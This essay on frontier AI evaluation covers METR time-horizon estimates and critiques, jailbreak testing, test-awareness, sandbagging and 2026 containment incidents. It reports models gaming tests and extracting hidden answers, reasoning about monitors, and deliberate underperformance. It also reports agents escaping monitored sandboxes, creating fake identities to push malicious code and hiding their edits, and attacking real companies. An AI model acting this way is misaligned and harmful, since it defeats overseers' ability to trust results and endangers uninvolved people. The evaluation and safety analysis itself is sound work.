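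Evaluators usually learn more by adding new tasks than by repeating the same ones, because after a run or two, further runs mostly repeat what they have already learned. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that when a model attempted one of METR's tasks several times, all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with a success rate that depended only on the model and the task's length.

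New tasks also help less if they resemble the old ones. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and a model that does well on one task in a family may do well on the rest. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR estimates the remaining uncertainty with the bootstrap. It draws task families at random, allowing the same one to come up more than once, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It recalculates the result for each of thousands of such samples, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The interval shows how much the result depends on which tasks METR happened to have. It doesn't account for errors in the human completion times or for a weak harness, so the true uncertainty is greater.

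Scoring is simple when the model has to find a flag, but an automatic check can miss much of what matters in other tasks. METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark.

For written answers, evaluators often use another AI model as the grader, as McFadyen and colleagues did for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. Grading more answers will mostly average out random mistakes, but it won't correct a consistent bias, such as scoring answers higher because they sound confident. To check for that, evaluators need people to mark a sample for comparison. AISI has published a statistical framework that evaluators can use to estimate an AI grader's reliability while also answering their original research question.

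AISI's HiBayES is a statistical framework that accounts for the nested structure of an evaluation, such as runs within tasks. AISI's optstop keeps running tests where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Its Transect tool helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript. Reading transcripts is useful because a pass rate counts every failure in the same way. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a review of 6,390 transcripts, describes refusals and faults in tool use, neither of which shows that a model lacks the ability being tested. METR also checks its runs for cheating before it publishes a result.

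### How METR calculates a time horizon

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. METR's time horizon addresses this by using human working time as a common scale for difficulty. The calculation assumes that a model's chance of success depends on the ratio of the task's length to the model's horizon. A two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, just as a 16-hour task is twice as long as an eight-hour horizon. Logarithms turn these ratios into differences, and base-2 logarithms express the differences as numbers of doublings.

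Let h be the model's horizon and t the time the task takes a person. The gap between them, in doublings, is log₂ h − log₂ t. METR needs a curve that turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1, and that gives exactly one half when the task is as long as the horizon. The logistic function does this:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(b × gap).

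Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope, b, of 0.6 per doubling. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the gap is −2 and b times the gap is −1.2. The probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%.

The same formula gives the horizon at 80% reliability. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than 4 hours, which is about 48 minutes. (METR's own version uses natural logarithms, in which the same slope is about 0.87.)

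| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

METR estimates h and b by finding the pair of values that makes the model's actual pattern of successes and failures most probable. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, much as in this example. They also found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3.

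The horizon describes how long a task would take a person, although people often take it to mean how long an AI can work by itself. An AI that succeeds at the task is usually several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean even odds on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

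### Criticisms of the time horizon

METR's chart of rising horizons is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress, and it has drawn a lot of criticism. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. One or two lucky successes on those tasks could noticeably raise a model's horizon.

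METR (2026) acknowledges that the shortage of long tasks is becoming a problem, and says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The January 2026 update added tasks and narrowed the confidence intervals, but models soon caught up with the new tasks. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

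The LessWrong critic also noted that developers can learn which topics to train on from METR's published task descriptions. The critic didn't accuse anyone of doing this deliberately, but developers want to improve their models' cybersecurity and machine-learning skills anyway. METR has since recalculated its results using only the tasks whose instructions and solutions are private. Most 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. METR traced the fall to a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The recalculation is decent evidence that leaked tasks aren't behind the general trend, but it doesn't fully answer the critic, since a developer could still train on the topics of the private tasks.

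Witkin argues more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that real jobs are messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained, rarely punish a single mistake and involve no other people. On the messier half of the longer tasks in the original study, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real work, but replies that performance rose at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. That is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't show that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do a professional's day of work.

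Witkin also objects to how METR measured human completion times. METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people recruited through its employees' contacts. It paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, and its bonus for speed went only to the fastest. In a separate experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers to fix problems in METR's code. METR says its horizons are based on how long tasks take someone new to the work, such as a freelancer, and that the growth rate matters more than the exact level. If every human time were too long by the same factor, the growth rate wouldn't change.

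Witkin answers that the errors probably aren't equal, because specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. This is a fair point, and METR itself says that errors in the times for long tasks could distort its estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025. But the errors would have to be enormous to remove the trend. The horizon grew about 3,300-fold between GPT-2 and o3. If the times for the long tasks were ten times too long and those for the short tasks were correct, the horizon would still have grown about 330-fold, and the doubling time would be nine or ten months instead of seven. Witkin is probably right that the absolute numbers overstate what the models can do, but goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the chart.

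The LessWrong critic also suspected that the steady trend comes from fitting a logistic curve. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many other curves give the same trend. The choice of curve matters more for individual models. When METR tried several reasonable alternatives, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons as much as doubled. The logistic curve can also give odd results. Opus 4.6 failed a few very easy tasks, which flattened its curve and raised its 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, that horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved.

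Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two look the same on the chart. Their curves allow for this flat stretch and predict results on unseen tasks better than a standard logistic fit does. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that longer tasks may also have flat or steep stretches.

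### Testing safeguards

No safeguard can stop everyone forever, and one that stops a curious teenager may not stop a criminal group. The result of a safeguard test therefore depends on what kind of attacker the evaluators assume. They have to decide how much skill, time and money the attacker has, and what kind of access.

OpenAI says the effort put into a test should match the kind of attacker the safety claim is about. If a developer claims its model can resist experts, a few hours of simple attempts can't support the claim. If the worry is casual misuse, testing with a large team and an unlimited budget may make the danger look greater than it is. In AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, expert testers using a custom harness found a universal jailbreak that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. This was strong evidence about what skilled attackers could do, but much weaker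 evidence about what beginners could do.

Skilled testers often defeat a model's safeguards eventually, so it can be more useful to measure how long they take than whether they succeed. The time to first failure is the number of hours testers work before they first get through. Evaluators have to define failure in advance, because a single harmful answer is much easier to obtain than a method that works on almost any request. They should also check that the answers would help an attacker, since a model can agree to a request and still give useless advice.

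Testing sometimes ends before anyone gets past the safeguards. Suppose five teams each work for 40 hours without success. If the chance of a breakthrough is the same in every hour, these 200 hours suggest, with 95% confidence, that the average time to a breakthrough is at least about 67 hours. (The calculation divides the total hours by three, or more precisely by the natural logarithm of 20.) The assumption of a constant chance is doubtful, because testers learn as they go and may be most likely to succeed in their last week. The estimate is still more useful than "no jailbreak found", which leaves out how long the testers tried.

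The time to first failure can also show whether safeguards are improving, as long as testers of similar skill attack the old and new versions. If the same people test both, they bring what they learned on the old version to the new one, and the new safeguards may look weaker than they are.

Evaluators also need to decide whether the developer's monitoring and account bans are part of the test. A filter that takes 30 hours to defeat may be good enough if the developer would normally notice the attempts and close the account on the first day. Developers often exempt testers' accounts from bans so that testing can continue. The test then measures only the filter, and someone has to test separately whether the developer would have noticed the attempts.

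## When a test score misleads

When METR tested GPT-5.4 in spring 2026, the first results pointed to a time horizon of about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting the tests. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded.

A score can mislead even when evaluators choose good tasks, a good harness and a generous token budget. Cheating and contamination make a model look more capable than it is. Refusals and sandbagging make it look less capable, and a broken task can have either effect. Evaluation awareness matters most in tests of behavior, where it tends to make the model look better behaved than it is.

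### Cheating

METR reported in June 2025 that frontier models were cheating on its tasks, and newer models still do. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. AISI needs a finer distinction because its cyber tasks require hacking. The model is supposed to break into the target system, but it is cheating if it breaks into the computer that runs the test. AISI uses the word "cheating" without assuming that the model meant to deceive anyone.

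METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs per model. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models tried to cheat on AISI's cyber tasks without being prompted to. A language model monitor read the full record of each run and labelled both the run and its individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had already found by hand to estimate how much it missed. Because the monitor misses some cheating, AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

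Every model in the study tried to cheat in some of its runs. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the test software for ways to get the answer. Some tried more than one method in a single run. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, and AISI concludes that developers' training methods explain much of the difference in cheating between models. This is mildly encouraging, since developers can change how they train a model.

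Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, because models did not consistently admit to it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may be because they misunderstood the rules. The chain of thought is not a dependable check either, because models often cheated without writing anything about it. Claude Opus 4.7, which chooses how much to write before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that the monitor labelled as cheating. Other models wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

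AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published results. This is some evidence that none has, but AISI would report the same thing if a model had cheated without anyone noticing.

### GPT-5.6 Sol under three scoring rules

When evaluators catch a model cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. That decision can matter a great deal, as it did in METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In some tasks, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

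METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which is between four and five doublings. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, that is more than two and a half years of AI progress.

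Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with four honest successes, two honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator drops those runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. Without cheating, the model might have succeeded in anywhere from none to all four of those runs, so its real success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

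METR's usual rule gives a model no credit for a task on which it cheats, even if it could have done the task properly, so the rule produces a cautious estimate of ability. But the estimate is only cautious if reviewers catch nearly all the cheating, because any cheat they miss counts as a success and raises the estimate.

Dropping the runs in which the model cheated works only if it cheats about equally on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, this removes runs that would probably have failed and makes the model look better than it is. For Sol, it also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

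Counting the cheating as success gives a figure far beyond about 16 hours, the upper limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. It also treats finding a hidden answer as equivalent to doing the work. Finding the answer takes skill, and someone worried about hacking would want to know about it, but the task was meant to measure a different skill.

METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement of what Sol could do. The confidence intervals don't solve the problem, because each assumes that its own scoring rule is right. The amount of cheating can also depend on the evaluator's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so another team might have got different figures from the same model.

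METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

I'd normally expect a safety evaluation to rest on firmer ground than this.

 

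OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and a trend is a poor guide to a model that departs from it, which is the kind of model safety evaluators most need to catch. But METR's conclusion was modest, and fully automated AI research was far beyond what comparable models could do. Publishing all three figures was also more useful than picking one, because readers can see how much the result depends on the scoring rule.

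METR has since updated its tasks. The update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Longer tasks help with the shortage of data at the top of the range, but they don't settle how to score a model that cheats on them.

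### Refusals, contamination and broken tasks

A refusal usually counts as a failure and lowers the score. Even a version of the model without safeguards may refuse some tasks. Evaluators look for refusals in the transcripts, and OpenAI recommends that they report the number of samples affected by refusals.

One of AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much refusals can change a result. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach and do, while a monitor watched their actions. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the 45% excludes runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, even though AISI was testing a pre-release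 version with the safeguards off. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs there.

The 45% is the better guide to what the model can do, and the 16% to what it tends to do when someone asks. But the 45% leaves out refusals, so it is accurate only if the model would have done equally well on the runs it refused, and it may have refused the harder ones more often.

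Contamination raises scores because the model has already seen the answers, or close variants of them, in its training data. A model can also find answers online during the test, which many evaluators would count as cheating. The problem is worst for public benchmarks that evaluators often reuse. The best defence is to write new tasks and keep them private. Running a private task means sending it to whoever hosts the model, so when METR tests openly available models on its private tasks, it uses only hosts that retain no data.

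Evaluators can also check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before attempting it. A model that can do so has probably seen the task, but one that can't may still have trained on very similar tasks. METR's check of Opus 4.6 did not rule this out.

Broken tasks are common enough that OpenAI wants evaluators to check for them routinely. Missing files, unreliable tools, a wrong answer key or a grader that requires details that aren't in the instructions all lower the score. A broken task can also raise the score, for example if its designers left the answer in a file or in the history of the code the model is working on.

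Evaluators look for broken tasks by reading the transcripts of failed runs and having people attempt the tasks. If a person completes a task, evaluators know it is possible. Human attempts are hardest to arrange for the longest tasks, and when neither a person nor a model has solved a task, evaluators may not be able to tell whether it is very hard or impossible.

AISI once misconfigured a cyber task and made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. A human might have reported that the task was broken, but a model told to find a flag may search more widely for one. Evaluators could also include impossible tasks deliberately, since any apparent success would have to come from cheating or a faulty grader.

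### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a serious problem in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Many of these use honeypots, scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave, and a model that recognises a honeypot can behave well for that reason alone. Awareness doesn't necessarily distort scores on other tests, since a model can recognise a maths test and still do the maths.

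Models are getting better at recognising alignment evaluations. In work that METR's *Notes* summarised in November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. They found that recent models could increasingly distinguish between the two, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a honeypot. This is more worrying than a general suspicion of tests, because a model that can tell the two kinds apart could show its full ability on a coding test but behave unusually well in a honeypot.

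AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of models before release. In 96% of runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

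A model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it or acting on it, so the 96% needs careful reading. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to whether a model acts on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

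Rates measured by different methods are hard to compare, even for the same model. Apollo cites 6.5% for Mythos Preview, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives about 29% of transcripts. Trends on a fixed measure, such as Anthropic's rise from 32% to 43%, are more informative than any single rate.

Evaluators can also try to make their tests more realistic. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, which covers three Claude models, reports that models did little better than chance when asked to tell its simulated coding sessions from records of real use. This shows realistic tests were possible for 2025 models on ordinary coding work. It is weaker evidence about newer models or about scenarios that must include an unusual temptation.

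### Good behaviour under suspicion

Good behaviour on a test is evidence that a model is safe only to the extent that an unsafe model would have acted differently. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that a model always behaves well, and a 10% chance that it behaves well when it suspects a test but misbehaves half the time when it doesn't.

If a two-faced model never suspected a test, it would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through ten runs without misbehaving. After ten clean runs, the evaluator could lower the estimated chance that the model is two-faced from 10% to about 0.01%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of runs, it would misbehave in only 2% of all runs and have about an 82% chance of getting through ten without misbehaving. The evaluator could then lower the estimate only to about 8%.

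A hundred clean runs would bring the figure down to about 1.5%, but only if the model's suspicion arose at random. If the only scenarios that don't arouse suspicion are ones in which the model has nothing to gain, running more of them won't help much.

A model that misbehaves while it suspects a test has still misbehaved. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give good reasons not to excuse such behaviour on the grounds that the model thought nobody real would get hurt. They studied an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an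 attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The best way to address the worry about good behaviour is to find out whether suspecting a test changes what the model does. Evaluators don't have to fool the model. If it behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, its suspicion doesn't distort the result. cheema calls this consistency evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in Claude's constitution. Evaluators can test for it by adding or removing the suspicion and comparing the results. When Apollo and OpenAI did this with o3, its rate of covert actions nearly doubled without the suspicion. The original test was misleading, but it did reveal the problem, and the comparison gave evaluators some idea of how far to correct the original result.

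This is a good reply in principle, but it depends on measurements that developers often don't publish. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. A good measurement of the effect of awareness would do much to settle that disagreement.

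A model that suspects it is being tested can be more dangerous in real use. Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones and attacked them. This is a counterexample to the argument that a model suspicious enough to behave well in every test may be just as suspicious in real use, and so behave well there too.

Experts haven't settled how much weight honeypots deserve. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 interviews and lists this question among the main disagreements. The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that testing before release is still necessary but wants to rely more on staged releases, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A model is less likely to behave as if it were being tested when it is in real use, but evidence from real use arrives only after people have been exposed to the risk.

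### Sandbagging

Sandbagging could be the most dangerous distortion of all, because it could hide exactly the abilities that a capability threshold is supposed to catch.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead its developers to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a related task. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment evaluation in 52% of the samples that gave it this reason to fail, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples.

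GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have recognised the test and avoided sandbagging for that reason. The scores slightly favour the first explanation, because they were so close to perfect that the model must have answered correctly in nearly all of the samples where it showed no clear signs of recognising the test. It may have recognised the test in some of those samples without writing that down, so the result is moderately good evidence, but not proof, that GPT-5.5 has no tendency to sandbag.

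A low score in a test like this would also need interpreting, because a model might take a warning about high scores as a hint that the user wants it to do badly. Researchers disagree about how much of o3's sandbagging this explains.

Reading the chain of thought has been one of the main checks for sandbagging. In 2025 METR judged sandbagging by GPT-5 unlikely after reviewing its reasoning and a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. This check is getting weaker. 凤凰网科技 reports that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this may also be able to plan to fail a test without writing the plan down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make models easy to monitor are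 weakening faster than they expected.

In December 2025, AISI announced on its blog that it had tested ten detection methods in an auditing game, in which one team prepares models, some with a hidden flaw, and another team tries to identify the flawed ones. Here the flaw was sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The advantage of a game is that someone knows the right answer, which is never true of a new frontier model. The searching team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Methods that examined only outputs failed when a sandbagging model convincingly imitated a weaker one.

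Training was better at recovering the hidden ability than at detecting sandbagging. Training on even a single correct demonstration of the task could restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a rise did not prove that a model had been holding back.

The reason for a model's low first score may not matter much for a decision about safeguards. If a little training makes the model good at hacking, the developer needs safeguards against that ability. But someone has to supply a correct demonstration for the training, which becomes harder as the tasks approach the limits of what human experts can do.

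## Keeping dangerous tests contained

To avoid underestimating how well a model can hack, evaluators switch off its safeguards, give it hacking tools and a large token budget, and sometimes connect it to the internet. The resulting agent can hack, has instructions to do so, and has little to stop it if it picks the wrong target. Most tests of biological knowledge carry less of this risk because, unlike a cyber agent that acts by itself, the model only writes text that a person would have to act on.

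In 2026, several of these tests reached real people and companies. In July, AISI was running one of them, and OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during another evaluation.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI was testing seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour, and had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs, and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used in 35.

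In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project to solve its challenge. It researched the people who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages, some with harmful files. The maintainer rejected the code.

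One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them, which makes the rate of misbehaviour hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%. If some of those runs continued what an earlier one had started, they aren't independent, and 21% is a poor estimate of how often the model would begin such an attack by itself.

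The activity began on Saturday 25 July, but AISI didn't detect it until Tuesday morning, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation itself, so an agent that used only ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

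None of the agents escaped from the sandbox or tried to. AISI had opened the connection on purpose.

### Causes, harm and disclosure

AISI blames the open internet access, the lack of live monitoring and the agents' persistence in pursuing a hard task. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could only solve the task by going beyond its scope. The misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

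AISI had accepted the risk of open access when models were weaker, and it admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It also had a warning from its own study of cheating, published on 21 July, four days before the attack began. In that study, a model responded to an impossible task by running code on an outside internet service.

The investigation found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had what AISI calls a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances. Much of the credit belongs to outsiders, including the maintainer who refused the code and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI accepts that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. People who had never agreed to take part in a test also had to deal with fake identities and hostile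 code.

Before going public, AISI notified GitHub, the platform that hosted the project. They worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to inform the users the agents had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties, worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, and arranged for METR to review the incident independently. The public learned of the incident a week after the alert. AISI then began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

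### Replaying the attack

In October AISI published its investigation of the model's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues summarised the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then edited the summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator answering its commands so that nothing reached the internet, or asked it directly about the attack.

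After about four edits, most of Mythos 5's outputs described attacking as harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A plain prohibition therefore stopped most of the attacks, and AISI probably should have included one in July. But a 12% failure rate is far too high if the prohibition is the only barrier, and with 25 samples the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. The prohibition might have worked better in the original instructions, where evaluators would normally put it.

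Using a different model would not have solved the problem. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked despite writing that the attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment evaluation. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm, so a monitor that searches for such reasoning would miss many attacks.

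### Claude models and a vendor's open connection

AISI knew that its agents were online, but in four other incidents, Claude models reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to evaluations built by the same outside partner, which it does not name. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts defined which systems were in scope.

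| Model | What it did outside the test |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
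| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

These incidents did more damage than AISI's, even though nobody had meant to give the models internet access. In a similar case, the evaluation company Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July that a misconfigured test had let an OpenAI model exploit a real website, because the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain.

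Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic discovered them in August only because it was collecting transcripts for METR's independent investigation. They included the Opus 4.6 incident, an attack on real companies that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

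Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that received the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness.

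Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays, it attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, so a clear statement of scope might have prevented some of the damage. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It has set requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Evaluators' access to models already depended partly on how well they protected developers' secrets, and it now also depends on how well they contain their tests.

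### Realism and containment

Disconnecting all tests from the internet would help contain them, but Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate the threat. Irregular sells this kind of test, but its argument, though limited, is sound, since a model that could normally look up a software flaw will do worse if it can't.

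How much access a test needs depends on its purpose. If agents only need to download tools, as at AISI, evaluators can put the tools in the sandbox beforehand or restrict the agents to a short list of approved sites. A test of whether a model could run an entire attack, including deceiving people, is harder to contain because evaluators have to simulate the people, and the model may notice. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

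A sandbox with limited connections can still leak information. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, which it had placed in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. AISI points out that agents could include sensitive information in the requests they send to outside services.

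Live monitoring allows evaluators to keep some connections open and block misuse as it happens. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. But a separate set of monitors that reviews the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A network rule that blocks every unapproved address is the better main barrier because the model's reasoning can't affect it, particularly as AISI has found that models are becoming harder to monitor.

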